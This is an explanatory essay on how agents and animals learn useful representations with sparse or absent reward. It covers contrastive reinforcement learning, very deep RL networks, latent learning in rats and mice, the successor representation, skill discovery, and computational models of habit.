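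To test the idea on Atari games, Lyle and Rowland modified Double DQN, a deep version of Q-learning. A separate, random network processed each screen, and the auxiliary signals were the changes in its outputs from one screen to the next, multiplied by 100. They compared this agent with the unmodified one, two that made many predictions of the ordinary value, and one that predicted the whole distribution of returns. The games were Pong, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest, Q\*bert and Montezuma's Revenge, which is notorious for how much a player has to do before scoring. They also made a sparse version of Pong by hiding the penalty for losing a point, so the agent could learn only from the points it won.

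Agents had better learning curves with random signals in the two sparse games, most clearly in Montezuma's Revenge. Scores also generally improved in the games with frequent reward, where Lyle and Rowland had expected the random signals to do harm, although learning in Seaquest was unstable. They also tried to make Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest and Q\*bert sparse by hiding the small, common rewards. None of the agents learned to play these versions reasonably well, so the evidence about sparse reward comes from only two games.

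Higher scores also don't show that the random signals worked by preventing collapse. An agent in Montezuma's Revenge can't learn the value of a reward it has never found, however good its features are. The random signals may have helped it learn quickly from a lucky first success, or they may have changed how it explored. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the same stored experience to agents with and without the random signals, then compare their features and how fast they learned from the first reward.

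*Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tracked feature rank, a measure similar to effective rank, in all 57 games of a standard Atari collection, with mixed results. Where reward was dense, the rank tended to rise considerably early in training. The paper suggests that the network was learning to separate screens that looked alike but had different value targets, as an agent in the corridor has to do with the key. In most games, the rank declined after the first checkpoint at 10 million frames, but not uniformly. Some agents made no consistent progress in Tennis, Solaris and Private Eye, but this did not seem to be due to the kind of collapse that the paper's remedy can prevent.

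The remedy adapts the random-signal task, partly because the original could interfere with learning from dense reward. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) describes this interference and gives Seaquest as an example. It can arise because the rewarded task and the random-signal task adjust the same hidden activity. Suppose the value error would change the activity by (0.075, 0.075) and a random signal would change it by (−0.1, 0.05). If the two tasks count equally, the activity changes by the sum, (−0.025, 0.125). With output weights of (1, 1), the value estimate then rises by 0.10 instead of 0.15. If the random signal counts three times as much, the change is (−0.225, 0.225) and the estimate doesn't move. When reward is absent, there is no useful value error for the random signal to oppose.

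The weight on the auxiliary task needs tuning. Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal gave agents in the 3D game ViZDoom the auxiliary task of predicting the images they were seeing or would see later. Agents without this task failed when each update used 8 steps of play instead of 128, and adding the task restored their performance. But too much or too little weight on the task hurt performance, and the best weight differed between scenarios. The researchers suggest that too much weight may do harm because the tasks conflict, but they did not measure this conflict.

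### Learning from one distant goal

An agent can also get useful targets by learning which situations lead to which others. Contrastive reinforcement learning does this with two networks. One turns the current situation $s$ and action $a$ into a list of numbers, $\phi(s,a)$, and the other turns a possible future situation $s_f$ into a list of the same length, $\psi(s_f)$. The score for the pair is $\phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(s_f)$, the sum of the products of matching entries.

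For each training example, the program takes a moment from the agent's past and a situation that the agent actually reached later in the same episode. It mixes this true future, $s_f^{(1)}$, with situations that followed other moments in memory, and trains the networks to pick it out by maximising

$$\log \frac{e^{\phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(s_f^{(1)})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(s_f^{(j)})}}$$

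Suppose the true future scores 2 and the other three candidates score 0. The fraction is then $e^2/(e^2+3)$, or about 71%. Collapsed features are enough to predict value when there is no reward, but here they could give each candidate only 25%. A network with collapsed features would therefore have something to learn from every batch, even if the agent had never come near its goal.

In the corridor, the agent keeps the key for the rest of the episode after picking it up, so the networks could use the key to rule out impossible futures before the door had ever opened. But the wallpaper is a better clue, because the true future always has the same wallpaper as the present, while a picture from a random episode matches it only about once in a hundred times. A contrastive objective can therefore produce a strong representation of something useless for reaching the goal.

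After training, the score estimates how much more likely a future situation is from the current one than it is in general. The policy learns to choose the actions that score highest for its given goal. Designers had usually included easy goals to help the agent learn to reach hard ones. *A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024) left out the easy goals. The agent always aimed for one difficult goal while it collected experience, although the policy also trained on other goals drawn from its memory during updates. The agent received no reward, but a person gave it some guidance by supplying an observation of the goal.

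The tasks were three jobs for a simulated robot arm and a spiral maze. Random movement never solved any of them.

| Task | Episodes of random movement, all failures | Average episodes to first success, single goal |
|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 600,000 | 3,197 |
| Move a block from one bin to another | 600,000 | 9,329 |
| Put a peg into a hole | 600,000 | 15,895 |
| Reach the end of a spiral maze | 400,000 | 11,724 |

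Liu and colleagues saved checkpoints and watched what the agents did. In all three robot tasks, the agent learned to move its hand to different places, then to nudge and slide the object, and then to pick it up and carry it, all before it had ever put the object in the right place. It also did things with no obvious use, such as flipping the lid over or pushing the block far away. Once it could reach the goal reliably, it put the object in new places less often.

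Single-goal training clearly beat a version of the same algorithm that practised on a human-designed range of easy, medium and hard goals. The other comparisons included a method that generates its own intermediate goals, and soft actor-critic, a common algorithm for robot control, with either sparse rewards or detailed rewards for progress. These alternatives rarely reached the goal, although the method with generated goals had some success in the spiral maze. Soft actor-critic with detailed rewards did earn more reward as training went on, so a broken implementation alone doesn't explain its failure.

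Single-goal exploration also worked much less well when Liu and colleagues replaced the two lists of numbers with one network that took in the situation, action and goal together. They concluded that the contrastive representations probably drive the exploration, but could not explain how.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. The algorithm in effect maximises an implicit reward that depends on its own representations. As the representations change, so does this reward. It favours exploring until the agent reaches the goal, then repeating what works. In controlled experiments, this behaviour came from learning a low-rank representation, one with few independent directions, and did not require a neural network. The finding makes a sophisticated-looking sequence of skills less mysterious,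 but also weaker evidence that a deep network has formed concepts.

### Very deep networks

Most reinforcement learning agents that receive a list of measurements, such as joint angles, have networks of only two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive agents with far more layers. The agents had to reach many different goals by controlling simulated bodies and robot arms, again without rewards. Agents with up to 64 layers spent two to five times as long near the goal as agents with four layers in the robot arm tasks, over 20 times as long in some large mazes, and over 50 times as long in tasks with a humanoid body.

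Performance often jumped at a particular depth. With four layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked upright. In a maze with a wall in the way, it still collapsed with 64 layers but learned to vault over the wall with 256. Performance in this maze kept improving up to 1,024 layers, although the network that chose the actions was then limited to 512 because training it with more was unstable. The jumps may look sharper than the underlying change, because most of the depths tested were two or four times the previous one.

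Depth also appeared to change what the networks represented. In a maze where the agent had to start by moving away from its goal, the four-layer network gave high scores to positions that were close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between. The scores from a 64-layer network followed the route through the maze. This is better evidence of a useful grouping than a new way of walking, because the scores show which positions the network represents as near each other.

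A deeper network may reach more of the maze, which gives it more to learn from. To separate this effect from the network's ability to learn, Wang and colleagues had one network collect all the experience while a deep and a shallow network learned from the same recordings. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did poorly when the collector was shallow. Depth therefore helped through both better exploration and a greater ability to learn from the resulting data. In preliminary tests on existing datasets, however, extra depth gave little or no benefit, which suggests that the result may not hold for every kind of recorded experience.

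In another test, the researchers trained agents only on goals up to three units away, then gave them goals up to six units away around a wall. Four-layer networks reached only the easiest of these goals, 16-layer networks had moderate success, and 64-layer networks sometimes reached the hardest. The deeper agents must have combined what they learned about short trips to make longer ones. One would expect such transfer if they had grouped positions by how the maze connects them, but the test doesn't show which internal features they used.

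### Concepts or good exploration?

Physics largely dictates the order in which the robot arm's skills appeared, since the arm can't push a block before reaching it or carry the block before gripping it. An agent that merely tried a growing range of movements would have gone through the same stages. So the order alone doesn't show that the agent had a concept such as "holding the block", which would have to apply wherever the block was and influence what the arm did next.

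Liu and colleagues examined one network before its first success. They placed the hand and block at many imagined positions and plotted the size of $\psi$ for each. It was larger at the walls and floor of the bin, which suggested that the network had learned where objects couldn't go. But the agent never visits positions inside a wall, so unfamiliar input might produce the same pattern. The plot would be more convincing if an untrained network lacked this pattern and if the trained network gave ordinary values to reachable positions that the agent hadn't visited.

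Researchers could test for "holding the block" in a similar way, using checkpoints from before the first success. They would train a probe on episodes with the block in one part of the bin and test it on episodes with the block in another. One important control is a probe trained on the raw input, which already includes the positions of the hand and block. Another is a network trained on the same recordings, but with the future situations shuffled between episodes so that it can't learn what really came next. If "holding the block" were just as readable in that network, learning what leads to what would not explain why it is readable in the agent.

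The different strategies that Liu and colleagues found after training would be good to test with an intervention. In the block task, one agent pushed the block against the wall and flicked it into the other bin, while another picked it up and dropped it in gently. A third used either method, depending on whether the block started near the wall. The third agent may have a concept of "near the wall", or it may have a separate response for each region it has practised in. Suppose researchers could find a direction in its hidden activity for "near the wall" and add it when the block was in the middle of the bin. If the first explanation is right, the arm should try to push and flick the block, and adding random directions of the same size should not have this effect.

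## What is learnt with no reward at all?

An agent can learn without reward and show no sign of it. Even if it knows the layout of the corridor, it has no reason to walk one way rather than the other when nothing there is worth having. Researchers test for this hidden learning by letting one group explore without reward, introducing reward later, and comparing this group with another that was rewarded from the start. If learning requires reward, the first group should improve as slowly once reward appears as the other group did. If it catches up almost at once, it must have learned something beforehand.

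### Rats that found food late

Hugh Blodgett used this design in 1929 with rats in a six-unit maze. One group found food at the end of every trial. A second group found none for the first two days, and a third found none for the first six. According to Knowt's *Tolman (1948)*, study notes on a later review by the psychologist Edward Tolman, the second and third groups seemed to learn little until the food appeared, and then their errors dropped sharply.

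Tolman and Charles Honzik published a similar experiment in 1930, with one trial a day. All three groups were hungry, according to the chart in Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction*, so hunger alone can't explain why they behaved differently. Simply Psychology's *Latent Learning* gives the treatment of each group:

| Group | At the end of the maze, days 1 to 10 | From day 11 |
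|---|---|---|
| Always rewarded | Food | Food |
| Never rewarded | The experimenter takes the rat out | The experimenter takes the rat out |
| Rewarded late | The experimenter takes the rat out | Food |

Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* shows from the original data that the rats that first found food on day 11 did as well on day 12 as those that had found it every day, and that they kept up afterwards. The simple temporal-difference learner in the corridor could not improve this much after one meal, because its estimates spread back by only one move per successful run. A rat that learned that way, starting from nothing on day 11, would have known only about the last turn on day 12.

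### Was there really no reward?

A maze without food may still be rewarding. Being lifted out may be a relief to the rat, and exploring may be satisfying in itself. This possibility mattered to psychologists such as Clark Hull, who thought learning depended on reducing drives such as hunger.

The never-rewarded rats had the same possible hidden rewards and no sudden improvement, so these rewards alone can't have caused the jump on day 12. But they could have caused slow learning in the days before, which stayed almost invisible until food gave the rats a reason to hurry. Suppose a rat's chance of taking the correct turn is

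$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is how much more the rat values the correct turn than the wrong one, and $k$ is its motivation. If hidden rewards have produced a difference of 0.1 at each turn and $k$ is 1, the rat chooses correctly 52% of the time, which looks like guessing. If food raises $k$ to 30, the figure becomes 95% at every turn at once. Hull's later theory had a term of this kind, in which the incentive multiplied the strength of existing habits.

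A different version of the experiment answers this objection better. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) describes rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty and ignored the food and water in a maze. When the experimenters later put them back hungry or thirsty, the rats rushed to the food if hungry and to the water if thirsty. Stronger motivation alone would amplify the preference for both places, so it can't explain why a thirsty rat chooses the water over the food. A defender of hidden rewards would have to add that the rats had learned separate responses for hunger and thirst while feeling neither.

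The argument continued, and later studies often set out to disprove reinforcement theory or to refute an earlier demonstration. The maze experiments show that rats can learn a route before there is food at the end of it, but they can't rule out that something in the rat's brain acted as a reward. In an artificial agent, a researcher can set the reward to exactly zero and see which updates remain.

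### Storing where each place leads

In the successor representation, an agent stores how often it expects to visit each situation in the future, with later visits counting for less. Carvalho and colleagues define it as

$$M^{\pi}(s,\tilde{s}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{I}[s_{t+1}=\tilde{s}] \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $\tilde{s}$ is a possible future one, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the agent is in $\tilde{s}$ and 0 otherwise. The count starts with the next situation, so it includes the current one only if the agent stays there or returns.

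Imagine a straight maze with three sections, A, B and C. The agent starts in A and moves left or right by tossing a coin. Moving left from A leaves it in A, and reaching C ends the trial. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the expected discounted visits are:

| Current section | Future visits to A | Future visits to B | Future visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.09 | 1.44 | 0.65 |
| B | 1.44 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

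These numbers don't involve reward. If the agent knows the probabilities of moving from each situation to each other one, in a table $\mathbf{T}$, it can calculate them directly as $\mathbf{M} = \mathbf{T}(\mathbf{I} - \gamma\mathbf{T})^{-1}$. Otherwise it can learn them with a temporal-difference update after each move from $s$ to $s'$:

$$M(s,\tilde{s}) \leftarrow M(s,\tilde{s}) + \eta\,\big[\mathbb{I}[s'=\tilde{s}] + \gamma M(s',\tilde{s}) - M(s,\tilde{s})\big]$$

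This update has the same form as the one for values, except that a visit replaces the reward. If all entries start at 0 and the step size $\eta$ is 0.5, the first move from A to B raises the entry for "from A, visits to B" to 0.5. With no reward, the same move would leave a table of values unchanged.

The agent needs one more thing, a record of the reward $R$ in each section. It gets the values by multiplying the two:

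$$V(s) = \sum_{\tilde{s}} M(s,\tilde{s})\,R(\tilde{s})$$

While every reward is 0, every value is also 0, and the agent has no preference between actions. Now suppose it finds food worth 1 in C. The value of A rises to 0.65 and the value of B to 0.79, although the agent hasn't been back to either. In A, going right is now worth 0.9 × 0.79 = 0.71, while going left, which leaves the agent in A, is worth 0.58. In B, going right is worth 1 and going left 0.58. The agent can head straight for the food on its next trial, as the rats did on day 12.

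The rats may not have stored anything like this table. An agent with a full model of the maze would also have changed its behaviour after one meal, by working out the route when it needed it. Blocking a passage would help to distinguish the two explanations, because the model needs one correction, to the blocked move, while the successor representation has to revise every entry that depended on the passage.

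Setting the reward to zero also doesn't remove the influence of earlier rewards, because the table depends on how the agent moves. An agent that already headed straight for C would store 0 future visits to A, 1 to B and 0.9 to C from its starting position, instead of 2.09, 1.44 and 0.65. If past rewards had taught it that route, the table would still reflect them.

The table also doesn't pick out the concepts that matter. In the corridor with the key, an agent that stored future visits for all 800 pictures would separate "key" from "no key", because a picture with the key leads only to other pictures with the key. It would separate striped wallpaper from dotted wallpaper just as sharply, because the pattern never changes within an episode. Storing predictions about every state is also impractical in large worlds, as Carvalho and colleagues note. One solution they describe is to predict a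 shorter list of features, but that requires a way to choose the features.

### Skills that nobody asked for

An agent can also practise skills during a period without reward. Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2018 called DIAYN, short for "Diversity is all you need". At the start of each episode, the program draws a skill number $z$ at random and gives it to the policy. A second network, the discriminator, predicts the number from the situations that the agent reaches. The agent earns a bonus for making the number easy to predict, so it learns recognisably different behaviour for each number.

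The full objective is

$$F = I(S;Z) + H(A \mid S) - I(A;Z \mid S)$$

with $S$ for the situation, $Z$ for the skill and $A$ for the action. The mutual information $I(S;Z)$ measures how much knowing the situation reduces the uncertainty about the skill. The entropy $H(A \mid S)$ rewards varied actions. The last term takes away credit for skills that differ only in the actions themselves, such as twitching left or twitching right without getting anywhere.

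In practice, the bonus for reaching situation $s$ is

$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that skill and $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability that the discriminator gives it. With four equally likely skills, $p(z)$ is 0.25. If the discriminator gives the right skill a probability of 90%, the bonus is 1.28. At 25%, which is guessing, it is 0, and at 5% it is −1.61.

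Simulated robots trained in this way learned to walk and jump. In several standard tasks, one of the skills solved the task even though the agent had never received the task's reward. This is less surprising if the agent has many skills, since one may happen to suit the task. A researcher still needs the reward to find out which one does.

DIAYN handles the wallpaper in the corridor better than the successor representation does. The agent can't change the pattern, and the program draws the skill number independently of it, so the pattern alone gives no clue to the skill. The agent controls whether it holds the key, so that can be a clue. But if there are only a few skills, the agent can make them distinguishable just by standing on different squares. There are five squares, so with more than five skills the discriminator couldn't tell them all apart by position alone, and the agent would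 have a reason to use the key as well.

The bonus is an intrinsic reward, so "no reward" here means only that the task gives none. The simulator's rules can also contain information about the task. For example, many simulators end an episode when the robot falls over, which gives an agent that is collecting positive bonuses an incentive to stay upright.

### Testing an encoder after freezing it

An encoder that has only watched recordings has no behaviour to score. (An encoder is the part of a network that turns a picture into hidden activity.) Researchers could add a policy to it and train the whole agent with reward, but this is slow, and the results vary a lot from run to run. Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, used two quicker tests. They froze the encoder and trained a linear probe on its output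 to predict one of two things:

- **Reward:** whether the current state brings a reward.
- **Expert action:** what a well-trained agent would do in this state.

The encoders were trained on 1.5 million frames from each of nine Atari games, without the rewards. The main task was to predict the network's own later representations from the current one and the actions taken in between. To keep the representations from collapsing, most of the encoders were also trained to predict which action had led from one state to the next.

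The reward probe's average F1 score over the nine games ranged from 52.7% to 67.7%, depending on how the researchers had trained the encoder. The score for predicting the expert's action ranged from 22.7% to 26.8%. When the researchers gave one encoder's prediction network a memory, its reward score fell from 64.9% to 62.2%, but its action score rose from 22.7% to 26.8%.

Zhang and colleagues then trained agents on top of the encoders and compared how well they played. Encoders that scored higher on the reward probe tended to produce better players, and the rank correlation was statistically significant (P < 0.001). The correlation was weaker for the action probe. The reward probe is useful for ranking encoders, with as little as one 600th of the computation. It doesn't show which concepts an encoder has, and it needs the same controls as any other probe.

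Reward still affected the encoder's training data, even though the encoder wasn't given the reward itself. The frames came from an agent partway through ordinary training with reward, so they showed the places such an agent goes and what it does there. Atari games also display the score on the screen, so an encoder could have learned to represent a change in the score simply because it was visible.

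### Mice in virtual corridors

A rat's performance on day 12 doesn't show what changed in its brain on days 1 to 10. In *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025) recorded 20,547 to 89,577 neurons at a time in mice, before and after about two weeks of training. The mice ran on a ball, surrounded by screens that showed two virtual corridors. One corridor's walls had a leaf texture taken from a photograph, and the other's had a circle texture.

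Thirsty mice in the task group could get water in one corridor, after a sound that came at a random point. They learned to start licking in that corridor before the water arrived. The unrewarded group ran through the same corridors and heard the same sounds, but got no water there and weren't thirsty. A control group saw only striped gratings. The virtual corridors moved at a fixed speed whenever a mouse ran fast enough, so the groups had similar visual experience.

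For each neuron, the researchers compared activity in the two corridors:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{(\sigma_1 + \sigma_2)/2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the neuron's average activity in a corridor and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. A neuron counted as selective if its $d'$ was at least 0.3 in either direction. For example, a neuron with an average activity of 3 in the leaf corridor and 2 in the circle corridor, and a standard deviation of 2 in both, has a $d'$ of 0.5.

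| Visual areas | Mice with reward | Mice without reward |
|---|---|---|
| Primary visual cortex (V1) | Little change in the share of selective neurons | Little change |
| Medial | Many more selective neurons | Many more selective neurons |
| V1 and lateral | Strong response to a new texture, which faded with familiarity | The same |
| Anterior | A signal that predicted reward | No such signal |

The most important result is in the medial areas, where the share of selective neurons rose in both groups, so water was not necessary for the change. Running in virtual reality was not enough to cause it, because the share did not change significantly in the mice that saw gratings.

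When Zhong and colleagues showed mice new sections of the same photographs, neural activity distinguished leaves from circles even in mice that had never seen either, so this distinction is not evidence that the mice learned the two categories during the experiment. Exposure did separate textures within a category. After the mice had become familiar with a second leaf texture, more medial neurons responded differently to the two leaf textures, again with or without reward. The task mice had a reason to tell the two apart, since they at first licked for the second texture too and stopped when it never brought water. The unrewarded mice had no such reason but showed the same neural change.

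In the anterior areas, by contrast, some neurons in the task mice became active in the rewarded corridor and stopped firing when the water came. Their activity began to rise several seconds before the first lick. In the second leaf corridor, which had no water, their activity was higher on trials when the mouse licked than on trials when it didn't. This activity looks like an expectation of reward. The share of such neurons increased significantly with training in the task mice (P = 0.007) but not in the unrewarded mice (P = 0.71).

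The reward-prediction signal is a more convincing difference between training with and without reward than ordinary selectivity in the anterior areas. Zhong and colleagues describe that selectivity as changing only with reward, but the P values they list for these areas are 0.026 with reward and 0.020 without, and they did not correct for the number of tests.

To test whether the unrewarded changes helped the mice later, the researchers ran an experiment much like Blodgett's on 23 other mice. Eleven of them first spent 10 days running past the natural textures without reward, seven spent the time running past gratings, and five had no such exposure. All of them then trained for five days on a simpler version of the task. The mice that already knew the textures learned faster, and one stopped licking in the wrong corridor after about 10 trials. By the end of training, all three groups did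 well.

It is less clear that the mice benefited from knowing these particular textures. They did better than mice with no exposure in the first two daily comparisons (P = 0.005 and 0.006), but the difference between them and mice that had seen gratings was significant on only one of the five days (P = 0.035). The grating group also differed from the unexposed group on the first day (P = 0.008), so getting used to virtual reality may have helped too.

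The experimenters kept water apart from the textures. In the last two days of exposure, the mice learned to drink from the spout, but only after the corridors had disappeared. Other rewards are harder to exclude. Zhong, in *Distinct streams for supervised and unsupervised learning in the visual cortex*, wrote that the unrewarded mice "just ran for FUN", and fun could count as a reward. But the mice presumably enjoyed running equally in both corridors, so it is hard to see how that enjoyment would teach their neurons to tell leaves from circles. The enjoyment could still have kept the mice alert enough to learn.

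### The same recordings, measured differently

Two groups of mice can have the same number of selective neurons and still differ in how their neural activity is organised. *How reward and experience shape neural population dynamics in mouse visual cortex* (2026) looked for such a difference by reanalysing the recordings from three mice in each group. The study came out of the Impact Scholars Program, a student research programme.

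The analysis arranges the activity in a three-dimensional table of neurons, moments within a trial, and trials. It then approximates this table as a sum of $R$ simple patterns, called components:

$$x_{ijk} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{R} u_{ir}\,v_{jr}\,w_{kr}$$

For component $r$, $u_{ir}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$, $v_{jr}$ is the strength at moment $j$, and $w_{kr}$ is the strength in trial $k$. One component might be a group of neurons that become active at the entrance to the corridor, mostly in trials with leaves. The number of components needed for a good approximation measures dimensionality, somewhat like effective rank.

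After learning, the rewarded mice needed 3.00 components on average and the unrewarded mice 4.17 (P = 0.028). The two largest components accounted for 90.1% of the explained variation with reward and 78.6% without. These two components also distinguished leaves from circles in the rewarded mice, but in the unrewarded mice the distinction was strong only in smaller components. The reanalysis interprets these results to mean that exposure can make neurons selective, but reward moves the relevant distinction into the dominant patterns of activity.

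This would fit well with what reward does to an artificial agent's hidden layers, but the evidence is thin. Part of the difference was present before learning, when the rewarded mice already needed three components at the corridor entrance and the unrewarded mice needed four. The reported effect size implies six values per group, so the test seems to have counted two time windows from each mouse as independent observations. The before-and-after comparisons of separate brain areas used five random samples of neurons from each of three mice as if they came from 15 animals. With one observation per mouse, the test could not have given a two-sided P value below 0.25. The list of unrewarded mice also includes the same animal twice, which may be only a typing error.

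The rewarded mice also differed from the other group in being thirsty and expecting water, so they may have been more alert or moved their whiskers more. The reanalysis corrected for running speed but had no measurements of alertness or whisker movement. A group of thirsty mice that got water at random in both corridors would help to separate the effect of thirst from the effect of learning which texture predicts water. For now, Zhong and colleagues' result and this one are compatible, since the first concerns how many neurons are selective and the second concerns how the neurons' activity is organised.

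### What a network saw but can't use

The rats could use what they had learned for a new purpose. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether neural networks can do the same. In one of their experiments, agents learned to find objects in a set of fixed mazes, seeing only the 5 × 5 block of squares around them. Each maze held 20 objects, but only 15 were used as targets in training. The agents were never asked to find the other five, although they passed them many times. These five differed between mazes, so the agents still learned to look for every object in at least one maze.

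Agents that learned from reward and agents that learned by imitating the best route both did well when they had to reach a familiar target from a new starting point, but much worse with the five objects that had never been targets in that maze. Some of their remaining success may have come from exploring until they found the object. The reward-trained agents also had to reconstruct what they saw, so they couldn't ignore the other objects during training.

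In a simpler experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained a network similar to a language model on 4,096 codebooks, each of which translated 40 symbols into other symbols. The training data included complete definitions of the codebooks and examples of messages being encoded. For some codebooks, the examples left out certain symbols. The trained network could still recite the full definitions of these codebooks, and it could use the missing symbols correctly when the definition was in its input. Without the definition in its input, it almost always failed to encode messages made of those symbols.

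A probe might well find the information in such a network, so this is another case of knowledge that is present but unused. Here, though, the right prompt is enough to make it useful.

The researchers' remedy was *oracle retrieval*, which adds three to seven earlier episodes, at least one of them relevant, to the network's input. In the codebook test, the relevant episode might contain the definition. The network then performed very well on the missing symbols. In the mazes, performance improved significantly but stayed well below performance on familiar targets, perhaps because the agent has to turn a memory into a long series of moves. Adding irrelevant episodes to the codebook network's input didn't help much, so the benefit didn't come from a longer input alone.

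Networks also have to learn how to use a retrieved memory. When Lampinen and colleagues left out training examples in which one part of the input helped with another, networks with retrieval scored only about 6% on the missing codebook symbols. They scored about 12% in a similar test that required reversing a stated relation between two things.

Damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for remembering particular events, impaired latent learning in some animal studies but not in others. Rats may therefore also rely partly on recalling earlier trips through the maze.

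Unlike Tolman's rats, the maze agents received plenty of reward in the same mazes, just not for the five objects in question. The experiment therefore shows that training for some goals can leave an agent poorly prepared for others, not that networks learn nothing when reward is absent. An agent that learned a successor representation would have had to record how often it expected to pass those objects, because its updates don't depend on the current target. When one of the objects was later rewarded, the agent could have used that record to reach it.

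Oracle retrieval also solves the hardest part of the problem for the agent, because the program already specifies which memory is relevant. Lampinen and colleagues deliberately left open how an agent could find that memory by itself.

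## When does a repeated action become a habit?

The rats in the latent learning experiments changed their behaviour as soon as food gave them a reason to. Well-practised behaviour, by contrast, can continue after the reason for it has gone. *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain* (Collingwood, 2025) gives the example of a driver who means to buy milk after work but absent-mindedly turns left for home. Repetition is plainly involved, but researchers disagree about what it changes.

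### The lever and the spoiled food

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food might press because it expects the food and wants it, or because the sight of the lever now triggers pressing. The rat's behavior looks the same in both cases as long as the food is good. Collingwood credits Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson with the first experiment that distinguished the two in lever-pressing rodents. They used a procedure called outcome devaluation, in which they gave rats the food away from the lever and then gave them lithium chloride, which made the rats ill and averse to the food. A rat that presses to get the food should then press less, while a rat that presses because it sees the lever should press as much as before.

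Experimenters give no food during the final test, because one taste of spoiled food after a press would teach the rat that pressing now has a bad result. Every rat eventually slows down without food, so experimenters compare rats whose food is spoiled with similar rats whose food is still good. If both groups press equally often, the pressing doesn't depend on what the food is worth.

A second test, contingency degradation, breaks the link between pressing and food without making the food less attractive. The experimenter may give food at random, whether or not the rat presses, or only when the rat does not press. The experimenter again measures how soon the rat stops pressing.

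Neither test measures a habit directly. Collingwood points out that a rat may keep pressing because its habit is strong or because its control over its own behaviour is weak. A rat that is confused, or has forgotten which food made it ill, would also keep pressing. But brain studies suggest that habit is more than poor attention. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues report in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* that experimenters have made behaviour more habitual or more goal-directed by inactivating particular parts of the prefrontal cortex and of the striatum, a deep brain region involved in learning and movement.

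### Practice, and how the lever pays

In 1982, Adams reported that devaluing food reduced lever pressing in rats that had earned it with 100 presses, but not in rats that had earned it with 500. Long training has since been the standard way to produce habits, although *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* notes that later animal studies have not always replicated the effect. Collingwood also describes work in which chronically stressed animals developed persistent responses earlier and kept them for longer.

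The reward schedule also affects when lever pressing becomes a habit. On a ratio schedule, the rat gets food after a certain number of presses. On an interval schedule, it gets food for the first press after a certain time, and earlier presses have no effect. Suppose one lever delivers a pellet for every ten presses and another delivers one for the first press after each half minute. A rat that speeds up from 20 presses a minute to 40 doubles its food on the first lever, from two pellets a minute to four, but still gets about two a minute on the second.

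Interval schedules produce more persistent pressing than ratio schedules, even when experimenters match the number of presses or rewards, so repetition alone can't explain the difference. Dickinson attributed it to the weak connection a rat on an interval schedule experiences between how much it presses and how much food it gets. DeRusso and colleagues held that connection constant and still found more persistence when the timing of the food was unpredictable. They concluded that the uncertain delay between press and food caused the persistence, and later experiments by Garr and colleagues supported their explanation over Dickinson's.

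Uncertainty about when food will come seems to promote habits, but uncertainty about whether it will come seems to hinder them. Thrailkill and colleagues found that habits formed more readily on a schedule where food always came than on one where it came only some of the time.

### A value that has gone out of date

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain has both a model-based planner and a model-free store of action values, and that habits come from the store. The usual rule for learning such values is Q-learning, which Carvalho and colleagues write as

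$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the situation that follows, $\eta$ is the step size, and the second term in the brackets is the value of the best next action. Like the stored value of going right in the corridor, the value of pressing doesn't change when the food is spoiled elsewhere. If it was 1 before, it is still 1 when the lever returns. Each press without food then lowers it. With a step size of 0.1 and no later reward, ten presses bring it down to 0.35. The value falls at the same rate in a rat whose food is still good, so the two groups would press equally.

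In this account, each system estimates its own uncertainty, and the more certain system has more influence. The planner makes good use of a few experiences, so it has more influence early in training. With enough practice, the stored values become reliable, and using them doesn't require a long, error-prone search, so they take over.

Contingency degradation is a problem for this account. When food comes only if the rat refrains from pressing, the rat can experience directly that pressing delays food and resting brings it. Such experiences update the stored action values, which should soon favour resting. Dezfouli and Balleine therefore argued that model-free learning cannot reproduce the persistence seen in animals, and Collingwood repeats their argument. Slow learning could keep the rat pressing for a while, but a defender of the account would have to explain why long training slows learning.

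### Strength from repetition alone

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, took reward out of the habit altogether. In their model, each action in a given situation has a habit strength $H_a$, which changes after every choice:

$$H_a \leftarrow H_a + \alpha_h\,(a - H_a)$$

The symbol $a$ is 1 for the action just taken and 0 for the others, and $\alpha_h$ is the learning rate. The quantity in brackets is an action prediction error. It measures how unexpected the action was, whatever came of it. If an animal starts at 0 and repeats one action without a break, the strength after $n$ repetitions is

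$$H_a = 1 - (1-\alpha_h)^n$$

At a learning rate of 0.01, habit strength reaches 0.63 after 100 repetitions and 0.99 after 500. If the agent chose the action only 80% of the time, its habit strength would level off at around 0.8.

The same rule describes how a habit breaks. If the animal switches to a second action after 500 repetitions of the first, it has to take the second action 69 times in a row before the two are equally strong. After 100 repetitions, it would need 49. More practice can't raise this number above 69, because strength can't exceed 1, so the rule predicts that extra training soon stops making the habit harder to break.

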